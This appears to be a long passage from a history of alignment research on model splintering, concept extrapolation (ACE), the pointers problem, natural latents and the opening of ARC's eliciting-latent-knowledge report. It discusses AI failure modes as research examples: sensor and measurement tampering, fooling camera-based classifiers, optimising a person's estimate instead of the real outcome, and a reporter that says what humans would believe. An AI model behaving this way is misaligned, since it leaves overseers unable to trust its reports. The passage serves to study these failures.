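Armstrong's main example borrows two imaginary kinds of object from Yudkowsky. *Bleggs* are blue, furry and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark. Most contain the metal vanadium. *Rubes* are red, smooth and cube-shaped, and they don't glow. Most contain palladium. An AI models objects by color and texture, and gets a reward for each red object it counts. It then refines its model to include shape and glow.

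The AI could now count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects. It could also use a weighted mixture of these, provided the weights add up to 1. Each of these rules gives an ordinary rube 1 point and an ordinary blegg none, so the goal has not splintered. The same is true if some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, as long as the other features still separate them.

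Atypical objects make the rules disagree. Armstrong gives one especially odd rule that an AI could learn in training: 1 point for a cube, half a point each for smooth and dark, and minus 1 point for red. The scores for some possible objects are:

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Average of the four features | Odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
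| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue cube, smooth and dark | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Red egg, furry and glowing | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

One furry rube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to splinter the reward. When an AI can see only an object's color, this odd rule does less harm than it might seem to, because the AI infers from the color red that the object is probably also smooth, dark and a cube, and gives it 1 point as usual.

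The naturalness requirement excludes a different kind of rule, such as "count every red object except this one". Without it, adding even an ordinary rube would splinter the goal, because a rule that leaves out the new rube also fits all the earlier examples.

A series of natural steps can hide an ambiguity. Suppose the training objects are all red cubes or blue eggs, but the AI's model includes only color. If the AI meets a wider range of objects before it learns about shape, it will keep counting red ones, and each change of model will seem natural. If it compares its final model directly with the training data, it will find that it can't tell whether it was supposed to count red objects or cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to check each new model against the original training environment as well as its previous translation.

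This check could also reveal differences that nobody noticed during training. If the AI later learns about the metals and finds many rubes with vanadium inside, it can look back and see that all its training rubes contained palladium. It then has a reason to ask its supervisors which kind it should count. If it can't ask, it can act more cautiously as its goal splinters further, for example by giving each object the lowest score that any plausible rule allows.

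### When people don't know the answer either

Armstrong distinguishes an AI's mistakes about clear human preferences from cases in which the preferences themselves are undefined. If a robot flips a Lego block over instead of putting it on top of another, any observer can see the error, and more feedback will correct it. When preferences are undefined, people have no settled view to report, so asking them doesn't help, and the AI needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity.

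*Honour* is one of Armstrong's examples of a concept that has already splintered. He imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. To a modern reader, the word covers reputation, integrity, chastity and vengeance, among other things, but people in many honour cultures would have felt it was a single thing. Telling Homer to use modern concepts would not solve his problem, since those may splinter too.

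Happiness may be the next concept to splinter. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats it as a bundle of correlated features. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts and a continuous sense of identity. An advanced AI could create beings with some of these features and not others. Armstrong thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being with no sense of identity could be happy, and that people will have to choose one. Some answers are still clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

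### Disputes over the definition

One commenter thought Armstrong's proposal combined two different problems. One is what machine-learning researchers call being *out of distribution*, when a system's inputs differ from those it trained on. The commenter imagined a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by color. It would mislabel a white cat, but only its inputs would have changed, not its features or probabilities. The other problem, the commenter suggested, is splintering, which happens when a learning system revises its own features.

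Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a solution to one problem might also work for the other. The commenter answered that it mattered for prevention. Designers might keep a system from going out of distribution by controlling its surroundings or teaching it to detect unfamiliar inputs, but preventing its own revisions from damaging its goal would require changing how it learns. The commenter agreed that once something had gone wrong, the options, such as switching the system off, were much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what an AI could do for itself without anyone switching it off.

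The cat example does count under Armstrong's formal definition, which allows a refinement to keep the same features and cover more environments. His own example is moving from training to a wider test. But the cat program has no list of the environments it is good for, so an outside observer has to make the refinement. The commenter's distinction therefore matters for practical systems, which would need a record of where their models apply.

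The commenter also noted that most neural networks never formally change their set of features, because they learn only by changing the probabilities. The commenter recommended defining rewards only on sensor readings and motor commands, so that the definitions would survive any refinement. However, this would bring back the problem of the agent that warms its thermometer with a cloth.

Another reader questioned the preference for natural refactorings. In the reader's example, the manager of a factory that sorts bleggs and rubes keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them there, but the simple rule is to sort every blegg. The correct rule has the form "every blegg except this one", which is the kind Armstrong wanted to exclude. The reader thought deferring to people might solve the problem, but worried that an AI might track too few features to realize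 it should ask.

If the robot's model included whether an object was on display, "sort the bleggs that are not on display" would be a simple rule. Armstrong recognized that what counts as natural depends on the features available. He pointed out that describing a room by its temperature is very different from describing it by how far that temperature is from a standard one. The definition of splintering therefore relies on a good choice of features, which a learning system might not make.

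### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman later reserved the term *model splintering* for the breakdown of a concept, and called the solution, extending the concept to the new model, *concept extrapolation*. They call the extension *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal or value.

Concept extrapolation aims to make imperfect safety methods more useful by letting a method that works in one environment carry over safely to the next. *Different views of alignment have different consequences for imperfect methods* describes a more conventional view, in which a sufficiently intelligent AI can get around any flawed safeguard. On that view, giving the AI a partly correct goal and also confining it to a text interface is not much safer than doing either alone.

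Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, tested the idea on CoinRun, a simple video game. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI tended to miss it and run to the end. In Armstrong's terms, "get the coin" and "go right" are two refactorings of the same training reward.

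*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found a simple remedy. After training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, the AI could find them anywhere. This works when designers know which features to vary. Aligned AI wanted a method for cases where no training examples separate the two goals.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the game *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. They then let a second agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without telling it when it earned a reward. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared images from these levels with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". A person could look at an example of success under each and provide a single bit of information by choosing the correct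 one. The agent then practised in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than one that just moved right, and often ran past the coin. The ACE agent turned back to collect it. This is good evidence that ACE found the intended goal in this game, but the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The comparison also lacks an agent trained with the true reward in the new levels, which would show how many of those misses were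 due to the game's difficulty. ACE had practice in the new levels that the standard agent did not.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In 2023, ACE was a proprietary algorithm, and the CoinRun paper gave few details of how it worked. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a full description in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). They define concept extrapolation as the problem of finding a classifier that makes as few errors as possible about a human concept $C$ on new, unlabelled data. The labels in the training data always agree with $C$, but they may agree with other concepts too.

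Since the labels can't determine which concept is the right one, ACE learns several. In the simplest version, it trains two classifiers, both of which must fit the labelled data. It then looks for new inputs on which they already tend to disagree. If the classifiers give an input $x$ probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of belonging to each category, the probability that the first chooses category 0 and the second category 1 is

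$$p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)$$

For example, if the first classifier gives a 60% probability that a picture shows a land bird and the second gives a 70% probability that it shows a water bird, the product is 0.42. ACE picks the inputs with the highest products and trains both classifiers to be more confident in their different answers. It does the same for disagreements in the other direction and leaves the remaining inputs alone. This should separate two concepts, such as the bird and its background, that were linked in the training data.

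The user has to give ACE the minimum share of new inputs on which the concepts differ. Two similar methods make stronger assumptions. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, works best if the concepts are statistically independent in the new data. D-BAT works best if they always differ.

One of Daniels and colleagues' tests used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. They measured how accurately each method identified birds and backgrounds after training on bird labels alone. They also measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background:

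| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% disagreement | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The best version of ACE was much better than DivDis at learning the background as a separate concept, but its lead in the hardest group was small compared with the variation between DivDis runs. The labels in this test included some exceptions to the usual pairing. On six other datasets, which had no exceptions, ACE did best when the user's minimum for how often the concepts disagreed was correct and fairly close to the true share. It did poorly when the concepts disagreed less often than the user had assumed.

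Daniels and colleagues used the correct test answers to work out which classifier had learned which concept. In practice, someone would have to do this with a few labelled examples, or by looking at pictures as in CoinRun. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither may have learned the intended concept.

They also tested ACE on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI makes its sensors report a good result that did not happen. The method had to distinguish real successes from fake ones on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. A technique that looks for signs of tampering did best on both. ACE came within one percentage point of it on Diamond in a Vault and beat the standard baselines on Generated Stories. ACE did not use the untrustworthy measurements, so it might still be useful against an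 AI that leaves no failed attempts for the other technique to learn from.

Independent evidence is thinner. *Goal Misgeneralization* confirmed the CoinRun failure but did not test ACE as a fix. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that the family of methods that includes DivDis and D-BAT is highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. ACE's reliance on a correct minimum suggests that it has a milder form of the same weakness. In 2026, the public case for ACE still appeared to rest mainly on the two papers with Aligned AI co-authors, the second of which the company also partly funded.

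The 2025 paper proposes future work on better ways to estimate how often concepts disagree and on further tests of monitoring AI systems in use. Both would continue to address the out-of-distribution half of Armstrong's original problem. In the bird and CoinRun experiments, the systems receive the same kind of images before and after the change, and people can easily recognize the right answer. By contrast, an AI that had replaced atoms with quantum fields in its model of the world would first have to find candidate goals in the new model, and its supervisors might not know which to choose.

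## The pointers problem

ACE and similar methods leave the last step to a person, who picks the right goal from the candidates. In November 2020, three months after Armstrong proposed the term model splintering, John Wentworth asked what makes a candidate right. People care about latent variables in their own models of the world, such as other people's happiness. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argued that nobody had a good account of what those variables correspond to outside a person's head. He considered this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

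### Demski's stable pointers

Wentworth borrowed the name from Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who began a series of posts on "stable pointers to value" in 2017 and later included them in the collection *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019). In programming, a pointer is data that gives the location of other data. Designers who can't write human values into an AI might instead give it a pointer to those values, such as an instruction to learn what its users want. The pointer is stable if following it gives the AI no reason to tamper with what it points to.

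In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski considers an AI that learns from examples to build bridges. If a classifier judges success from camera images, the AI can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers could add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't foresee every trick available to a system that keeps learning.

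A better design, which Demski calls *model-utility learning*, resembles Hibbard's two-step method. The classifier judges the state of the AI's learned model instead of the camera image, so a video no longer counts. If the AI's theory of physics changes, it retrains the classifier on the original examples, much as Soares had suggested for the diamond-making system. Demski thought this could resolve an ontological crisis without new labels.

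Because people had to label the examples, the category "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. No further example can separate the two, because someone would have to label it both positive and negative. Demski suggested asking people to judge the AI's hypotheses directly, for instance by classifying imaginary worlds in which bridges are built but nobody labels anything. The AI would then have to explain its model in terms people understand, which is another translation between ontologies.

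### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth begins with an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news reports. She ranks worlds with such pictures low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

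To find the source of the failure, Wentworth replaces the person with an idealized agent, so that human irrationality plays no part. His argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a causal model, a network of variables $X$ in which arrows run from causes to effects. It picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $E[u(X)\mid do(a)]$, where $do(a)$ means that the agent brings $a$ about and does not merely observe it.
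2. Most of the variables are latent. People's eyes receive light, and they infer trees, cars and other people from it. Atoms are latent too, since no video of a tree reveals where every atom is.
3. The agent's utility depends mainly on latent variables. People value other people's happiness, not patterns of light.
4. The agent cares about the true values of those variables and not its estimates. Someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.
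5. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. People who value the happiness of ghosts want the ghosts to be happy, and don't just want to believe that they are.

An agent can care about far more than it thinks about. If its utility is a sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent only needs to compare the values of $f(X_3)$. People can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without estimating it. An AI that learned values by watching people's choices would miss that they value it, because their choices make no predictable difference to the stranger.

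The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI an objective. Wentworth chose the name because latent variables feel like real things, rather than parts of a model, to the person who has them, which raises the question of what real things, if any, they point to.

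An AI trying to help such an agent will inherit her mistakes and predict badly if it plans with her model. If it uses its own, the variables in her utility function may not exist there, so the function may be undefined.

### Smiles and happiness

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Wentworth. A woman wants as many as possible of the 100 people in her town to be happy, but she can see only whether they smile. Half of them are happy. Happy people smile 90% of the time and unhappy people 10% of the time, so

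$$P(H\mid S) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.9$$

where $H$ means that someone is happy and $S$ that they smile. By the same calculation, someone who isn't smiling has a 10% chance of being happy. An AI can either give everyone a fixed grin, which leaves their happiness unchanged, or make 20 unhappy people happy:

| Action | People smiling | Her estimate of how many are happy | Number actually happy |
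|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Give everyone a grin | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Make 20 people happy | 66 | 63 | 70 |

If each happy person counts for one point of utility, she estimates that the grins are worth 90 points, but they are actually worth 50. An AI that maximizes her estimate will hand out grins, while an AI that maximizes $H$ will help the 20 people.

The woman's own model would give the right answer if she knew what the AI was doing. Forcing a smile breaks the link between smiling and happiness, so $P(H\mid do(S))$ is just 0.5. This suggests that the AI should describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. Wentworth finds that this works only if the person can predict all the effects of an action, has an accurate model and can fit the action into it. For example, a premodern thinker could not have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

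So far, the example has also assumed that the AI's model has a variable for happiness. Suppose it instead has separate variables for pleasure and contentment. In the town today, the two almost always occur together, and each is present in 90% of the people who smile. The AI then discovers a drug that gives everyone pleasure and destroys their contentment. Giving the drug to the whole town is worth 100 points if happiness means pleasure and none if it means contentment, and the figure of 0.9 is consistent with both meanings. Wentworth acknowledges this difficulty in his opening example. The AI's mistake there was to optimize the person's estimate instead of her real utility, but that explanation assumes that a real utility exists.

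### Demski's reply

Demski endorsed Wentworth's statement of the problem but doubted that anyone should impose a solution from outside. The person might not want a correspondence between the two models to be found and applied. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not, it could make plans that she has no reason to trust, even with a perfect copy of her utility function. From her point of view, the best AI would use her prior as well as her values. If she had good reason to trust the AI's more advanced model, an AI that reasoned from her prior would come to trust it too.

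Readers had objected strongly to an earlier version of this idea, because people's actual beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski answered that he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not whatever an AI might extract from their behaviour. People have sometimes found out that things they valued were not real, and he thought an AI should learn how they think such discoveries ought to be handled.

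Wentworth still expected a general method for matching models to exist, provided that it could report an error when there was no match. De Blanc's map cannot do this because it always produces an answer. Wentworth agreed that the AI would have no obviously correct way to proceed after an error.

In January 2021, Demski published a longer response, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. He thought readers were confusing several related problems. One problem is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean to evaluate them better. Another is that people's behaviour fits many different sets of values. Armstrong had shown that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, since a learner could still get the values exactly backwards. Demski identified Wentworth's main subject as *ontology mismatch*. Even an AI that knew a person's values and beliefs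 perfectly would not automatically know how to pursue those values in a different ontology.

His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model that links every pair needs ten connections, while a model with a hidden cause needs only five. The hidden variable is useful in practice because it makes the model shorter and quicker to use. But people then want to eliminate depression itself, as if it were an additional fact about the world.

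Suppose people could only think of depression as a single thing, while their AI had a detailed model of the symptoms but no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is cured, and it would be less effective if it adopted their cruder model. Demski thinks translating between the models is only close to the right answer, because a good translation may not exist.

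He proposes looking at the problem from the perspective of the person being helped. If a psychiatrist also had a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that had led to better treatments, you would probably trust their judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even without understanding the theory. By the same reasoning, an AI should use models that people believe are good at tracking the things they care about. The goal is for the AI's estimate to follow the true value, as far as people can judge, rather than match their own estimate.

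This handles the grins, because the woman knows that a forced smile is poor evidence of happiness. It helps less with the drug, because if she has never distinguished pleasure from contentment, she has no settled belief about which of the AI's variables tracks happiness better. Demski accepts that people may need philosophical help in such cases, and he rewrites Wentworth's ghost example to show why. In his version, people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation, drop the values too, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. An AI might correctly predict their first reaction, but they would not trust that reaction.

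One commenter was not worried by this example, because most of a person's values don't depend on the ghost variable. Someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family. Another pointed out that people who light incense for ghosts might also do it to fit in with their neighbours, or because they like incense, so the AI would have other motives to work with. These are fair points about ghosts, but happiness is much harder to remove from human values without losing most of those values.

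### Would an AI simply understand?

Another commenter argued that a highly capable AI would understand English well enough to know what a wiser version of the speaker would want the words to refer to. People could then identify the right variables in the AI's model just by describing what they wanted.

Wentworth answered that the AI must also do what people mean. Suppose designers train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still provide a design with a harmful side effect that the person is unlikely to notice before pressing the button.

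The commenter thought this was a different problem, which could be called the motivation problem. An alien that fully understood the concept of human happiness might still not care about it. By contrast, a child who believes in ghosts has a concept that refers to nothing. Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI, people have to know which ones they are, or have some other way to pick them out, before they can train the AI to pursue them. He agreed that getting an AI to follow a correct specification was a separate task.

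After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, another reader thought events had largely settled the question. If you ask a language model connected to a robot to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table instead of looking for other butter. Nobody had to give it a mathematical definition. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines can't learn what ordinary words refer to. It is weaker evidence about cases like the drug, where the words don't determine the answer, and it doesn't show where in the network the concept of butter is or whether the AI's plans depend on it.

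### Kosoy's fixed ontology

In a review published alongside *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, called its question important but very similar to de Blanc's. De Blanc had considered a single agent changing its ontology, while Wentworth considered a person and an AI, and the two used different kinds of models. Kosoy thought Wentworth's causal networks might be a better approach, but that the post did little to show it.

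Kosoy's main criticism was that Wentworth treats a person as having one fixed model, although people learn. It would be more accurate to give them a prior over many possible models, and then to define a utility function that applies to all of them. She proposes to start with a simple ontology whose states, $S_{\text{ont}}$, have rewards given by a function $r$. The ontology is deliberately incomplete. It limits how likely each state is to follow another but doesn't always give an exact probability. Every hypothesis the agent considers must be a more detailed version of this ontology, with its own states $S$ and a map $\iota$ that assigns each of them to a state of the ontology:

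$$S \xrightarrow{\;\iota\;} S_{\text{ont}} \xrightarrow{\;r\;} \mathbb{R}$$

The reward of a detailed state is therefore $r(\iota(s))$. The woman in the earlier example might have an ontology with just two states for each person, happy and unhappy. One hypothesis could describe people as brains and another as souls, as long as each classified its states as happy or unhappy. New evidence would shift her confidence from one hypothesis to the other without changing the definition of her goal.

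The formula has the same form as de Blanc's $U\circ\phi$, but de Blanc's agent has to construct $\phi$ by comparing two finished models, whereas each of Kosoy's hypotheses includes its map from the start. This prevents the crisis, but the agent can never consider a hypothesis that has no such map. The ontology must also be loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be, or the agent could, like AIXI-atomic, force strange evidence into concepts that don't suit it. The proposal doesn't choose between pleasure and contentment either, since two hypotheses could describe the same brains and predict the same observations but classify different states as happy. Kosoy leaves open what an agent could be sure to learn in that case.

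She also considers how an AI could use this kind of utility function on someone else's behalf. Like Demski, she thinks it should adopt the user's prior as well as their values. But if the user already acts almost optimally given that prior, it isn't obvious how the AI could do better. She answers that the AI has different sensors and different ways of acting, including access to a programmable computer, which lets it consider a richer set of hypotheses.

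### Rewards that nobody perceives

Kosoy had studied a related problem a year before Wentworth's post. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) described agents that do not perceive their reward directly but can estimate it by an experiment, which may be costly. One example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. If her donation saves a life, she will probably never see it.

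If the reward can depend on any hidden state, the agent may have no way to learn what to do. Kosoy constructs a case with two hypotheses that predict the same observations but recommend different actions, so no amount of experience can show the agent which is right. The same problem arises with the coin under a cup in the discussion of de Blanc's method, because the agent never sees which side is up.

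Her solution is to define states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, for every way it might act. Two states that no experiment could distinguish are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by probability. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, some experiment that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

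Because the definition mentions only actions and observations, such a reward function applies automatically in every ontology. AIXI's reward has the same advantage, but Kosoy's agent can care about things it isn't looking at. In one of her examples, an AI that wants paperclips can shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the AI see the metal but also sets off machinery and ruins the paperclips. The AI can test its methods by opening the shutter occasionally, then keep it closed and value the paperclips inside.

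The drawback is that the agent can't value anything beyond the reach of all its possible experiments. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that could save its client only by blocking a bullet and being destroyed. If death means receiving the same blank observation forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state and get the same reward, whether or not the client survives. The definition also seems to allow a form of self-deception that Wentworth's fourth premise was meant to exclude. If an agent could permanently replace all its future sensor readings with favorable ones, every later experiment would give good results, so the state would count as good.

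### Natural abstractions

Wentworth was more hopeful about matching one model to another directly because, as he had already written in *The Pointers Problem*, some latent variables clearly correspond to patterns in the world. For example, trees grow in many places, and examining one gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction.

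The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalizes this idea. It holds that many different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. If it is true, a person's concept of a tree should have a close match inside a capable AI, and solving the pointers problem would mean finding that match. In April 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

The mathematical side of this work led to *natural latents*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the possibility that two models make identical predictions but have completely different internal structures, a difficulty made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have also found what look like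 human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks appear to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions that would guarantee a translation between models.

### The conditions for a natural latent

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models may explain these observations with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

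- *Mediation.* Once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives you no further information about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas. If two small regions of the gas are some distance apart, you can determine the temperature very precisely by measuring either one, which gives redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of how molecules move in the other, which gives mediation.

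Their central result is that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. The exact version has a short proof. Redundancy means that Alice can calculate her variable from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and always get the same answer. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once Bob's variable is known, so the two calculations are also independent. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's variable fixes the value of Alice's.

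The converse also holds. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her variable must be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition. Without further assumptions about Bob, only a natural latent gives her this guarantee.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the pointers problem requires that Alice's concept can be calculated from Bob's variables. This is possible if Bob's variables fully explain how the two observations are related, even if Bob doesn't have Alice's concept. If both agents use natural latents over the same observations, each agent's latents can be calculated from the other's.

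### How much error the guarantee allows

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two observations, the uncertainty left in Alice's variable once Bob's is known is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

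where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ measure how far the variables are from satisfying mediation and redundancy. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, then does the same again. The two medians usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the coin's bias determines her median to within about 0.12 bits.

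In the smiling example, this depends heavily on having enough evidence. Suppose people's happiness stays the same for two weeks and their smiles on different days are otherwise unrelated. If the woman sees each person once a week, one smile or frown leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether they are happy. Her happiness variable could then be uncertain by as much as 0.94 bits given the AI's variables, so there is almost no guarantee. If she sees them every day, each week leaves only about 0.014 bits, and the limit falls to 0.028. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping many observations into two large batches, because their error limit gets worse as the number of separate observations rises.

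### Where the guarantee stops

For the temperature agent at the start of this history, natural latents are a partial solution. A quantum model makes the same predictions as a classical one for a warm gas, so if its variables explain how distant regions are related, the old temperature can be calculated from them. In a very cold region, the two models predict different observations. The theorem assumes that the predictions match, so it doesn't apply there, which is also where the average energy of motion and the thermodynamic temperature no longer correspond.

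Some concepts have no natural latent behind them, and Wentworth and Lorell state that one does not always exist, either exactly or to within a given error. An exact natural latent requires the two observations to share some quantity (the redundancy condition) and to be independent once that quantity is known. The happiness of ghosts fails the redundancy condition because nothing anyone observes would determine it. That failure is a useful warning, close to the error report that Wentworth wanted in his exchange with Demski. But a variable can fail the test and still matter, as with the missing person in Wentworth's original post, who leaves few traces but is no less important for that.

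A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only one set of probabilities, those on which Alice and Bob agree, and the AI's actions can change the conditions under which they hold. If pleasure and contentment are both natural latents over the same observations, they contain the same information, so either can stand for happiness under those conditions. The drug changes the conditions, and the proof does not determine which of the two the AI should follow once they differ. Armstrong described the same gap with bleggs and rubes. A powerful AI with a goal would have reasons to create unusual situations, in which the guarantee is weakest and people would most need it.

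The idea that different minds converge on natural latents is also still a hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect it, but they do not prove that training produces such variables. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are related, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either observation alone, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

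Finally, knowing that a translation exists isn't enough to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. Their Alice and Bob have models with clearly separate variables, but a trained neural network consists of billions of numbers. Somebody would have to find the variables in the network before using them in any calculation.

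## Eliciting latent knowledge

Finding the variables in a neural network that correspond to a human concept is hard. Designers might instead train the network to answer questions in ordinary language, but people can only reward answers that look right to them. Paul Christiano wrote several posts about this difficulty in 2021, and that December he and two colleagues presented it as the open problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), or getting a model to report what it has worked out.

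### Honest answers and human answers

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano worried that an AI trained on questions people had answered themselves would learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. The two policies differ only on questions that people would get wrong. An AI that already has a model of people could predict their answers with little extra machinery. Christiano hoped to remove this advantage by also using the machinery for honest answers to narrow down the possible models of a human, so that its complexity would "pay for itself".

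He describes a harder case in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. An AI whose model has no concept of a tree must translate into the human's model before it can talk about trees. The simplest way to translate might be to generate a video from its own model, then work out which situation in the human's model could have produced that video. This gives wrong answers whenever the video is misleading. This failure could happen even if the AI had no other use for a model of people, and Christiano thought his earlier method did not solve it.

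One researcher spent a week with him on a miniature version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The resulting notes, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, are now marked obsolete because of the ELK report.

### The SmartVault

That report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organization. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. An AI operates the machinery using a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones.

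The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. Demski's bridge-building AI had the same weakness. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found plans that fooled all of them.

To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to infer that someone hacked it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without understanding the trick. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple scenes that people can judge with confidence, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

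To look for failures, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of linked variables like those in Yudkowsky's proposal for readable models. They expect real networks to be much more complicated, but a reliable training method should at least work in this simple case. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

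Let $z$ stand for all the predictor's variables, $a$ for the actions and $v$ for the predicted video. Two very different reporters could answer whether the diamond is safe:

- The *direct translator* computes $f(z)$, where $f$ converts the predictor's variables into the human one. Here it would check each point in space for the diamond.
- The *human simulator* computes $P_H(\text{safe}\mid v, a)$, the probability that a person would give after seeing the video and the actions.

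### Two reporters with the same score

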